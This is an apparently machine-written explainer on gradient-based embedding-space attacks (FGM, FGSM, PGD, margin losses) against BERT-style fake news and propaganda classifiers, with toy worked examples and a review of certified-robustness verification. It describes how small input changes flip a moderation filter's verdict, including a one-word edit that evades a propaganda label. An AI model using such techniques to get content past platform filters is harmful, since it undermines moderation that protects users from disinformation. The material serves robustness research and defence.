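# Embedding-space attacks on transformer text classifiers, with fake news detection as the main case

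## What does a transformer text classifier read, and where can it be perturbed?

Most research on fake news detection treats it as a text classification problem, in which a program assigns a text one of two labels, "fake" or "real". The program is usually a transformer, a neural network that represents text as lists of numbers (vectors) and mixes those vectors over many layers before it computes an answer. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is the standard example. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, report that large platforms commonly run machine-learning classifiers on user content, either as a first filter before human review or as a fully automatic system. People whose posts are blocked then have a reason to look for a version that gets through.

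An adversarial attack searches for a small change to the input that changes the classifier's verdict even though the original verdict is still correct. Most attacks on text change words or letters. An embedding-space attack leaves the words alone and shifts the vectors that represent them inside the model. The idea comes from image classification, where adding faint noise to a picture can change its label. It is harder to apply to text because a shifted vector generally doesn't correspond to any word.

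### What counts as a fake news classifier

The name covers several rather different tasks. Przybyła and colleagues put four of them into BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on credibility classifiers.

| Task | What the classifier receives | What makes a text count as "fake" | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole news article | It comes from an outlet that journalists rated as hyperpartisan, left or right | 60,235 |
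| Propaganda | One sentence from a news article | Annotators marked a propaganda technique in it | 12,675 |
| Fact-checking | A one-sentence claim plus evidence from Wikipedia | The evidence refutes the claim | 172,763 |
| Rumours | A Twitter thread, opening post and replies | The thread starts from a rumour | 8,694 |

Only the fact-checking label comes close to meaning "this is false". An accurate article from a hyperpartisan outlet counts as fake in the first task, and some rumours turn out to be true. In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) make the same distinction between fake news detection, which deals with news articles and includes labels unrelated to veracity, such as satire, and fact-checking, which assesses claims.

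The article classifier cannot look anything up. It was trained on many articles from outlets of known reputation, and it classifies new ones by how they are written. In the fact-checking task, the model also receives evidence, such as a passage about David Bowie's worldwide sales alongside the claim "David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica". But it still only compares one text with the other, and BODEGA lets the attacker edit both. An attacker can therefore change the label from "fake" to "real" without making the claim truer or better supported. Rewriting the text's style, emotional tone or framing can be enough, even with the core claim intact, as *MANTIS* (2026) illustrates.

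These classifiers also make errors when nobody is attacking them. The fine-tuned BERT in BODEGA has an F-score (a measure combining missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is best) of 0.94 on fact-checking, but only about 0.75 on articles and on rumours, and 0.64 on propaganda.

### From a headline to a verdict

Przybyła and colleagues give an example of a false headline that a filter should catch: *Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!* Suppose we give it to a BERT model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to detect fake news.

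First a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary fixed in advance. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Many researchers use Hugging Face's open implementation of BERT, whose documentation gives a default of 30,522. The headline comes to eleven tokens, counting the exclamation mark, if the vocabulary contains each of its words whole. A rarer word would be split into two or more pieces. The tokenizer also adds a classification marker at the front and a separator at the end, bringing the total to thirteen.

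At this point each token is a number, its place in the vocabulary. The model uses the number to pick a row from the embedding matrix, a table with one row per token. In the base-sized BERT, each row has 768 entries and the table holds about 23 million numbers, roughly a fifth of the model's 110 million parameters. The row is the token's input embedding, and it does not depend on context. For example, "plant" gets the same row in a headline about a reactor and in an article about gardening.

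The rows alone carry no information about word order, so the model adds some:

$$x_i = E[t_i] + P[i] + S[s_i]$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th token, $E$ is the embedding matrix and $P[i]$ is a vector for the $i$-th position. $S[s_i]$ marks whether the token belongs to the first or second text of a pair, so it is the same for every token in a single headline. The position vectors are learned in training, like the rest of the model. *StructBERT* (2019), a BERT variant with the same input format, has position vectors for up to 512 tokens, which is also Hugging Face's default for BERT. A longer news article is cut off at the limit unless the developer splits it.

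In each of the twelve layers that follow, a step called self-attention gives every token a new vector that draws on the vectors of all the others, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After a few layers, the vector at "plant" also depends on "power" and "radioactive".

The predicted label depends on only one of the thirteen vectors from the top layer, the one at the classification marker. Fine-tuning adds one new weight matrix, which turns this vector into a score for each label. For two labels, the matrix has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. Devlin and colleagues also adjust all the existing weights during fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents this as the basic pattern for fast classification, but notes that the marker's vector leaves out useful information held in other tokens and layers.

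The margin is the score of the current verdict minus the score of its strongest rival. When it falls below zero, the verdict changes. With two labels, the margin $m$ also fixes the probability that the model attaches to its verdict, $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so one can calculate the margin from published probabilities. In BODEGA's propaganda task, an older type of network labelled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 94.76% probability, a margin of about 2.9. An attack program tried 26 reformulations and ended up changing a single word, "Despite", to "Given". The network then labelled the sentence "no propaganda" with 54.65% probability, which puts the margin of the old verdict at about −0.19.

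### Characters, tokens, embeddings

An attacker can interfere with this process at the level of characters, tokens or input embeddings.

Character edits work by changing the tokenizer's output. A hurried reader may not notice "nudear" in place of "nuclear", but the tokenizer probably doesn't have "nudear" in its vocabulary. It then breaks the word into odd pieces or substitutes a token for "unknown", and the model looks up quite different embedding rows. Some character edits have no effect. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists adding an accent to a letter as one kind of edit, but the lower-case version of BERT strips accents by default when it lowercases text, so the added accent should be gone before the lookup.

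An attacker can replace, insert, delete or reorder tokens. Replacement is by far the most popular choice, according to Roth and colleagues. Przybyła and colleagues imagine this kind of edit for the headline, replacing "approaching" with "coming".

The remaining option is to let the tokenizer and the lookup run as usual and then add a vector $\delta_i$, the perturbation, to the embedding of each token:

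$$x_i = E[t_i] + \delta_i + P[i] + S[s_i]$$

For the eleven tokens of the headline that makes 8,448 numbers, each of which the attacker can turn up or down by any amount.

That freedom makes gradient methods possible. Tokens have no values in between. "Approaching" and "coming" are two rows in a table, and a token number halfway between theirs belongs to some unrelated word or to none. An attacker who edits tokens therefore has to try replacements and run the model on each one. The headline allows about 336,000 different replacements of a single token and about 51 billion of two, most of them nonsense. Input embeddings do have values in between, and the model computes its scores from them with smooth arithmetic, so a slight shift in an embedding moves the scores slightly. A single backward pass through the network produces a gradient, which gives the direction and rate of that movement for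 all 8,448 numbers. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) brought such perturbations to text, and applied them to embeddings because the discrete encoding of words allows no infinitesimal change. It used a recurrent network rather than a transformer.

Swapping the headline's vectors for those of a weather report will change the verdict, as it should, so an attack is only meaningful if the perturbation is limited. Attackers therefore set a budget, usually written ε (epsilon), and require that the perturbation be no larger than ε under some norm, such as its Euclidean length or its largest single entry. The effect of a given ε depends on how the budget is divided and on the scale of the embeddings. If all eleven tokens share one Euclidean budget evenly, each gets $\varepsilon/\sqrt{11}$, or about 0.3ε, whereas a budget per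 token gives each the full ε. Miyato and colleagues normalise their embeddings, because a model in training could otherwise make any fixed ε harmless by growing them. Their ε of 5 on film reviews therefore doesn't indicate what an ε of 5 would do in BERT.

A small perturbation in embedding space also does not always correspond to a small change in the text. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that inserting the word "not" adds only one token but can reverse a sentence's meaning.

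### Who can change what

Someone who posts on a platform submits text, which the platform's own software tokenizes and converts to embeddings, so the user cannot enter an embedding vector directly. Miyato and colleagues noted early on that a perturbed embedding maps to no word and that an outsider presumably cannot access the embedding layer. They therefore presented training on such perturbations only as a way to make a classifier generalise better, and no longer as a defence against an adversary.

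A researcher with a copy of the model can feed it any vectors directly, because Hugging Face's implementation has an optional input, `inputs_embeds`, that takes vectors in place of token numbers. A pure embedding attack is therefore mainly a test of how far the input embeddings have to move before the model's classification changes. It becomes a threat to a deployed filter only when someone finds actual words that have the same effect, and Przybyła and colleagues warn that a search along the gradient may end at points that don't correspond to any real text.

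An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from his control over its input. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, which may include a probability or only the verdict. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) presents an attack that needs only the verdict. The two kinds of access can also be combined. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues run a white-box attack on one model, then try the resulting texts on another model whose weights they do not use. This is probably the most practical use of gradients against fake news classifiers, because many of them start from the same few public models.

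Przybyła and colleagues consider both the pure white-box and the pure black-box setting unrealistic for a content filter. Platforms rarely publish their models and often update them, but outsiders can guess the general design. BODEGA therefore uses a "grey box" setting, in which the attacker can query the classifier for verdicts and scores and knows its architecture and training data, but not its weights. It leaves out gradient-based attacks, so its results apply to word and character edits and only indirectly to embeddings.

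### How to count a successful attack

Take 100 test texts, of which the classifier gets 90 right, and let an attack change the verdict on 60 of those 90. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that flipped, 60 out of 90, or 67%. The after-attack accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier still gets right once each has been attacked, 30 out of 100, or 30%. Either number follows from the other if one knows the accuracy beforehand:

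$$\text{after-attack accuracy} = \text{accuracy before} \times (1 - \text{success rate})$$

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues report that their white-box attack cut the accuracy of a BERT news-topic classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%, which works out to a success rate of about 97%.

BODEGA's "confusion score" is the share of all attacked texts whose verdict changed. Its denominator differs from that of a success rate because, in the benchmark's untargeted setting, the attacked texts include some the classifier had already misclassified. If 4 of the 10 misclassified texts in the example flipped too, the confusion score would be 64%, even though the attack would have corrected the classifier in those four cases. BODEGA also has a targeted setting, closer to what a spreader of fake news wants, which attacks only non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly identified and counts only changes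 to "credible".

All of these figures depend on how much editing the experimenter allows. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) compared two word-replacement attacks, TextFooler and an older one built on a genetic algorithm. TextFooler had the higher published success rate, but testing both search methods under the same limits on edits showed that the improvement came from TextFooler's more lenient limits.

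## How does the gradient tell an attacker which way to move the embeddings?

One backward pass gives the slope for each of the headline's 8,448 numbers, so an attacker doesn't have to nudge them one at a time and rerun the model. The attacker must then decide how to use those slopes to divide the perturbation budget among the numbers.

### From slopes to a direction

Attackers usually start from the same loss that developers use in training. For a text whose correct label is $y$, that loss is $L = -\log p(y)$. It is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Let $x$ stand for all the input embeddings of the text laid end to end, and $\delta$ for the perturbation laid out in the same way. For a small $\delta$,

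$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x)$$

The dot product $g\cdot\delta$ multiplies each entry of the perturbation by the slope for that entry and adds up the results. The sum is a first-order estimate of the change in loss, which treats the loss as linear near $x$. Its error grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length.

Suppose the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to $\varepsilon$ (an L2 budget). The dot product equals the length of $g$ times the length of $\delta$ times the cosine of the angle between them, so the best choice is to use the full length and point it along the gradient:

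$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

The fast gradient method (FGM) moves the embeddings a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the loss gradient $g$. To first order, this step raises the loss by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$. Miyato and colleagues applied the method to text, with the embeddings of all the words joined into a single vector.

Now suppose the budget instead allows each entry to move by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. The entries no longer compete for a shared length, so each should move the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss:

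$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

Moving every entry by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss gives an estimated rise of $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this step for images as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The paper pointed out that the rise grows with the number of entries while the largest single change stays at $\varepsilon$, so thousands of tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In its simplest case, a logistic regression told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM raised it to 99%, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on pixel values between 0 and 1.

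FGSM keeps only the sign of each slope, so an entry that barely affects the loss moves as far as the one that affects it most. FGM moves each entry in proportion to its slope. Sajad U P (2025) chose FGM for this reason in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, stating that it produces smoother perturbations in a continuous embedding space.

### A classifier with three tokens

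A toy classifier makes the arithmetic visible. It reads the text "officials secretly met", and each token has an embedding with only two entries. The classifier averages the three embeddings with fixed weights and turns the average into a "fake" score:

$$s = w\cdot(0.2\,e_1 + 0.7\,e_2 + 0.1\,e_3) - 1, \qquad w = (2, -1)$$

The score $s$ is the margin of the "fake" verdict, so the probability of "fake" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Since $s$ is linear in the embeddings, its gradient with respect to each token's embedding is that token's weight times $w$.

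| Token | Weight | Embedding | Contribution to the score | Gradient of the score | Embedding after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| officials | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.00 | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.11, 0.44) |
| secretly | 0.7 | (1.0, −0.2) | 1.54 | (1.4, −0.7) | (0.70, −0.05) |
| met | 0.1 | (0.0, 0.1) | −0.01 | (0.2, −0.1) | (−0.04, 0.12) |

The contributions add up to 1.53, so $s = 0.53$ and the probability of "fake" is 0.63. Almost all of the score comes from "secretly".

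To lower the score, the attacker moves the embeddings against the gradient. The six gradient entries have a Euclidean norm of 1.64, so with a joint L2 budget of 0.35, FGM lowers the score by 0.35 × 1.64, or about 0.58. The score $s$ is then about −0.05, the probability of "fake" is 0.49, and the verdict is "real". The last column of the table gives the three perturbed embeddings. "Secretly" moves by 0.33, "officials" by about 0.10 and "met" by about 0.05.

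The first-order estimate is exact for this score because the score is linear. For the loss, which is a curved function of the score, the estimated rise is 0.21 and the actual rise is 0.25. But the loss and the score have the same best direction, so the attack is the same whichever one the attacker uses.

### One budget for the text, or one for each token

The toy attack put more than 90% of its squared length into one token, because a joint budget lets the attacker spend it wherever the gradient is steepest. A budget per token forbids that. Under such a budget, the best perturbation normalises each token's gradient separately, and every token moves the same distance. Here are three ways to spend a total length of 0.35 in the toy:

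| Kind of budget | Limit | Change to "secretly" | Score afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, whole text (FGM) | 0.35 in total | (−0.30, +0.15) | −0.05 | real |
| L2, per token | 0.20 for each token | (−0.18, +0.09) | 0.08 | fake |
| Per coordinate (FGSM) | 0.14 for each entry | (−0.14, +0.14) | 0.10 | fake |

Only the joint budget changes the verdict. But the comparison favours FGM because it measures all three perturbations by Euclidean length, and FGM is designed to lower the score as much as possible for a given length. If the limit were instead on the largest change to any single entry, which is 0.30 in the FGM attack, FGSM could change all six entries by that amount and lower the score to −0.36.

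With a budget of ε per token, the maximum norm of the whole perturbation grows with the length of the text. It is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ tokens, or about 22ε for a 500-token article. A joint budget keeps the total at ε, but an attacker can concentrate it on a few tokens.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, use a joint budget for transformers. They treat a text's embeddings as one matrix and limit the Frobenius norm of the perturbation, which is its Euclidean length over all entries. *TAVAT* (2020) sets a separate limit for each token, on the grounds that some tokens matter much more to the task than others. It scales each token's limit by the size of its perturbation relative to the largest one in the text. If the perturbations followed the toy's gradients, the factors would be 1 for "secretly", 0.29 for "officials" and 0.14 for "met". The division would then be uneven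 again, as it is with FGM under a joint budget.

A published ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses. Sajad U P trains a phishing classifier with an ε of 0.01 under a joint L2 norm. Hoque, Rahman and Hossain (2025), in *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1*, train classifiers for Bangla hate speech with an ε of 0.1 per coordinate. The second ε is ten times the first, but changing all 8,448 numbers of the headline by 0.1 each produces a change with a Euclidean length of 9.2, over 900 times the first budget. Zhu and colleagues avoid part of this problem in one of their tests by setting ε to 1% of the norm of the text's embeddings.

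BERT adds a token vector, a position vector and a segment vector, so an attacker can also choose which of these embeddings to perturb. In *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims*, Meng, Devasier and colleagues (2020) tried all seven combinations while training a model that picks out claims worth fact-checking. Perturbing only the token vectors gave the best F-score for such claims, 0.839, and the worst combination gave 0.824. It is unclear why the results differ, because the model adds the three vectors together, so the gradient with respect to each is the same, and so is the effect of a given shift. The difference may come from chance in training, or from an implementation in which several tokens or texts share one position or segment vector.

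### What the toy leaves out

The weights in the toy example stay fixed at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 when the embeddings change. In a transformer, self-attention computes the weights from the embeddings, so a perturbation changes both what a token contributes and its weight.

We can add this to the toy example by making each token's weight proportional to $e^{q\cdot e_i}$, with $q = (2.20, 0.84)$. This $q$ reproduces the old weights at the starting point, up to rounding, so the score is still 0.53. But the norm of the gradient rises from 1.64 to 2.52. Moving "secretly" now lowers its contribution and also reduces its weight, and moving the other two tokens can draw weight away from it.

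With the same joint budget of 0.35, the first-order estimate of the score is −0.35, but the actual score after the FGM step is −0.26. The step lowers the weight of "secretly" from 0.70 to 0.51 and changes the direction of the gradient. For "officials", the gradient goes from (−0.27, −0.46) to (0.13, −0.54), so the first entry of that word's embedding should now move the other way. If the attacker recomputes the gradient and corrects the perturbation a few times without exceeding the budget, the score falls to −0.27. The gain is small in this example, which has a single attention step and six numbers to adjust, but it could be larger in BERT, which has twelve layers that each mix the tokens again.

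A step that is too long can lower the loss. Meng and colleagues illustrate this with a curve on which a short step along the gradient raises the loss, but a long one passes over the peak and ends at a lower loss than it started from.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by arguing that networks behave almost linearly, which would make FGSM's single step close to optimal. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The first-order estimate therefore appears to be least reliable in the direction attackers use. FGSM still works often enough to be useful, but this finding undercuts the original explanation for why it works.

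### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The usual remedy is to take several short steps and recompute the gradient before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard strong attack on image classifiers. For input embeddings with a joint L2 budget it works as follows:

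1. Start with a perturbation of zero, or with a random one inside the budget.
2. Add the current perturbation to the embeddings, run the model and compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Take a step of length α along the normalised gradient.
4. If the perturbation is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction.
5. Repeat from the second step, either a fixed number of times or until the verdict changes.

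Zhu and colleagues write one round as

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert_F\le\varepsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert_F}\right)$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the return to the budget in the fourth step. With a budget per coordinate, the attacker steps along the sign of the gradient and clips every entry to the range from −ε to ε. The word "projected" in the name refers to this return. It has nothing to do with replacing a perturbed vector by the embedding of an actual token, which is a separate problem.

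In the toy example with fixed weights, a step length of 0.2 lowers the score from 0.53 to 0.20 in the first round. The second step would make the perturbation 0.4 long, so the attacker shrinks it to 0.35, and the score falls to −0.05. Further rounds change nothing because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so PGD ends at the same point that FGM reaches in one step.

The extra steps can matter a good deal for real networks. Mądry and colleagues attacked an image classifier they had trained to withstand PGD. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty, with the same limit on the change to each pixel in every attack. A similarly trained network for handwritten digits had 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 89.3% under a 100-step PGD attack repeated from 20 random starting points.

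A single step may be enough to defeat an undefended network. Mądry and colleagues used FGSM to cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained digit classifier from 99.2% to 6.4%. They also found that, for smaller budgets, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to end up close to where PGD does. PGD's extra steps help most when the budget is large or the model has already been defended.

PGD could get stuck on a minor peak of the loss and miss a much better perturbation elsewhere. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but with very similar losses. Some of the successful perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, so following that gradient alone would never have led to them. Zhu and colleagues found similar agreement on RoBERTa, a close relative of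 BERT, where 100 random starts with a budget of 1% of the embedding norm reached almost the same loss. These results give some support for using PGD to measure a text classifier's sensitivity, but they cover only small budgets and don't rule out an isolated peak that gradient methods never reach.

The gradient also has to come from the network under attack. During training, many transformers use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network on each pass, so successive PGD steps would use gradients from slightly different networks. An attacker can turn dropout off. Zhu and colleagues want it on because they use PGD in training, so they keep the same parts switched off through all the steps for a batch.

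### The margin as a target

The training loss is a roundabout target for someone who only wants the verdict to change. The margin loss goes after the margin directly. If $z_k$ is the model's score for label $k$, the attacker minimises

$$\ell(\delta) = z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k\ne y} z_k(x+\delta)$$

and has succeeded once this falls below zero. Many versions stop rewarding further progress when the rival label leads by some chosen amount, so that the search doesn't waste effort on a text whose verdict has already changed.

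With two labels, FGM and FGSM move the embeddings in the same direction whether they raise the training loss or lower the margin. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, and its gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the current verdict. Both methods discard the size of that factor. It can still matter numerically when the classifier is very confident. At a margin of 20 the factor's size is about two billionths, and rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic can distort the direction of the loss gradient, whereas the margin's gradient does not shrink in this way.

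With more than two labels, as in classifying news by topic, the gradients of the two losses can point in different directions. The training loss pushes the embeddings towards all the rival labels, in proportion to their probabilities, while the margin loss pushes them towards only the strongest one.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD on a margin loss from earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and it was slightly weaker than the training loss. The hardened image classifier kept 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps on the margin loss and 45.8% after 20 steps on the training loss. On digits, the figures were 94.0% and 93.2%, with 40 steps each. These results give no reason to expect the margin loss to do much better against a two-label fake news classifier, unless the margins are so wide that the numerical problem sets in.

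### What the steps cost

FGM and FGSM need one forward and one backward pass, plus another forward pass to check whether the prediction has changed. PGD with $K$ steps needs $K$ forward and backward passes. This much computation is rarely an obstacle when attacking a single text. Zhu and colleagues ran PGD for 2,000 steps per text to estimate carefully how far the loss could rise.

The computation becomes a serious burden when developers use the same formulas to perturb every training batch. Hoque and colleagues chose FGSM because it halved training time compared with PGD in preliminary trials. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) used the multi-step method of Zhu and colleagues on a base-sized model but left it out when training the large one because of the repeated passes.

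A single gradient step has also been used to attack news texts. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) encoded each news item as a single vector of 512 numbers, shifted it once with FGSM and an ε of 0.05, and had a decoder write a new text from the result. The target was a recurrent network that sorted news into four topics with 90% accuracy. The predicted topic changed for about 15% of world news, 25% of business news, 28% of sports news and 33% of science and technology news. These rates are weak evidence of how easily a small edit would change the predicted topic of the original text, because the experiment compares two texts that were both written by the decoder, and the decoder was unfaithful even without an attack. For example, it turned a report about American cyclists at the Athens Olympics into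 one about Indian cricket.

### Random perturbations of the same size

An attacker needs the gradient because a small random shift usually has little effect on a classifier. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and a perpendicular shift doesn't change the loss in the first-order estimate. For the headline's 8,448 numbers, a random perturbation typically changes the loss by about 1/92 as much as an FGM perturbation of equal length (the square root of 8,448 is about 92), and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

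The toy has only six numbers, so random perturbations work better there. With the fixed weights, a random perturbation of length 0.35 typically raises or lowers the score by about 0.23. To change the verdict, it has to lower the score by 0.53, which happens about once in 630 tries.

Training experiments also support the idea that random noise rarely hits the harmful directions. If it often did, training on noise should teach a network to resist FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier that got 89.4% of FGSM images wrong. After training with random noise of the same size per pixel, the error rate was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on FGSM images reduced it to 17.9%.

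Miyato and colleagues made a similar comparison by training classifiers on film reviews with perturbed embeddings and measuring their errors on unperturbed texts. Random perturbations reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 7.20%, and gradient-guided ones reduced it to 6.21%. Neither experiment used a transformer, and the second measures only how useful the perturbations are in training. The factor of 92 is an estimate for small perturbations. Large enough random perturbations will also disrupt the embeddings, so the gradient's advantage should shrink as the allowed perturbation size grows.

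## How small a perturbation changes the verdict, and what does that say about word changes?

The critical size is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the verdict. An attacker with a fixed budget learns only whether that budget is enough, not the critical size itself. For the toy classifier with fixed weights, the critical size is the margin divided by the gradient's norm, which is 0.53 / 1.64, or about 0.32.

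That figure is for a joint L2 budget. If the attacker may move only one token, the critical size is 0.34 for "secretly", 1.19 for "officials" and 2.37 for "met". If the attacker may move all three, a limit of 0.24 per token is enough to change the verdict.

A transformer has no such formula because its gradient changes as the perturbation grows. Researchers instead look for lower and upper bounds on the critical size.

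### An upper bound and a lower bound

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the critical size, the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the verdict. If PGD changes the verdict with a perturbation of length 0.35, the critical size is at most 0.35. The attacker can then try smaller budgets until PGD fails, but this failure doesn't establish a lower bound, since a better attack might have succeeded.

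A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the verdict. The largest size for which the proof succeeds is the certified radius. To find it, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start with a radius of 0.01 and double it until the proof fails. They then repeatedly halve the interval between the largest radius that succeeded and the smallest that failed.

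Computing the critical size exactly is infeasible for most networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes that the problem is NP-complete even for networks built from ReLUs (a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero), and that one exact solver already fails on a small classifier of handwritten digits. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) formulated an exact search for transformers whose attention layers use sparsemax instead of the usual softmax, but they tested it on lane departure warnings for cars, not on text. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that exact methods still do not scale to BERT.

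### Pushing bounds through attention

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method for proving robustness in transformers. The method covers all perturbed embeddings within a ball and bounds each number inside the network, one operation at a time. The lower and upper bounds are linear functions of the perturbed embeddings.

Multiplying by a weight matrix is easy, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. The method encloses a curved function of one number, such as the exponential in attention's softmax, between two straight lines over the range the number can take.

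Attention also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the perturbed embeddings. If $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, two planes enclose their product:

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$$

In the toy example, let $x$ be the attention weight of "secretly" and $y$ the number $w\cdot e_2$ that this weight multiplies. Suppose $x$ can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and $y$ from 1.4 to 2.2. At the starting point, where $x = 0.7$ and $y = 2.2$, the true product is 1.54, but the lower plane gives 1.38. This gap of 0.16 is the largest error the lower plane can make, and it equals the product of the two widths, 0.2 × 0.8. Halving both widths would cut the largest error to a quarter. But the errors of one layer widen the ranges that enter the next, so they build up with depth.

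At the end, the method has a linear lower bound on the margin, $a\cdot x + b$, where $x$ is now the embedding of the perturbed token. The worst point in a ball of radius ε around the original embedding $x_0$ gives

$$m \;\ge\; a\cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon\lVert a\rVert_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

where $p$ is the norm that defines the ball. For L2, $q$ is also 2, and the last term looks like the FGM estimate with $a$ in place of the gradient. The difference is that this inequality holds everywhere in the ball. If its right-hand side is positive, the verdict cannot change.

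An older method, interval bound propagation, keeps only a minimum and a maximum for each number. It does not track which numbers depend on the same embedding, so it cannot cancel a quantity that is added in one place and subtracted in another.

Linear bounds take longer to compute, because every token's output depends on every token's input. Shi and colleagues save time by carrying the bounds forwards through the attention layers and tracing them backwards only through the rest. On small models and one graphics card, their method took 24 to 27 seconds, compared with 140 to 181 seconds for tracing everything backwards. The radii were almost the same, at 0.946 and 0.947 on Yelp reviews under L2.

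### How large the certified radii are

Shi and colleagues trained classifiers with one to three layers to recognise positive and negative reviews, either from Yelp or from SST, a collection of film reviews. They simplified the layers' normalisation step to make the proofs tighter. For ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words, they let one word's embedding move at a time and computed the radius. They also tried every other word in the vocabulary in its place and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the verdict. These are the averages under L2:

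| Reviews | Layers | Certified radius, intervals | Certified radius, linear bounds | Distance to nearest word that changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

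The certified radius on Yelp shrinks by a factor of almost seven from one layer to three, while the distance to the nearest verdict-changing word hardly changes. Most of the shrinkage probably comes from looser proofs, although the deeper models could also be more sensitive. We can't tell from these numbers, because the word distance is a weak upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the verdict. Words are scattered points, and a perturbation directly toward the decision boundary can usually be shorter than the distance to another word. In the toy example, the direct perturbation of "secretly" is 0.34 long, while the nearest other word, "quietly" at (0.8, 0.3), is 0.54 away and gives a score of −0.10. A gradient attack on the same sentences would narrow the gap between the certified radius and the upper bound.

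When two words could move, each within its own ball, the certified radii were roughly half as large, at 0.290 for the one-layer Yelp model and 0.035 for the three-layer one. The sentences in that test had at most 16 words, so the comparison is approximate.

The radii also vary by word. After dividing each radius by the length of the word's embedding, Shi and colleagues found the smallest values mostly at sentiment words such as "terrible", "great" and "best", and the largest mostly at full stops and "the". On 100 SST sentences, these values identified the words that matter to the sentiment better than the size of the gradient did. But the test used a one-layer model, for which the proofs are tightest.

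### Tighter proofs since 2020

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) replaces the pairs of linear bounds with a kind of zonotope, a set described by a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise terms, which keeps track of how values that depend on the same noise term vary together. The paper reports average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous best. Huang and colleagues, however, write that the method verifies no more than Shi's and is mainly more efficient. The two claims may refer to different versions of Shi's method, the fast one and the one that traces everything backwards.

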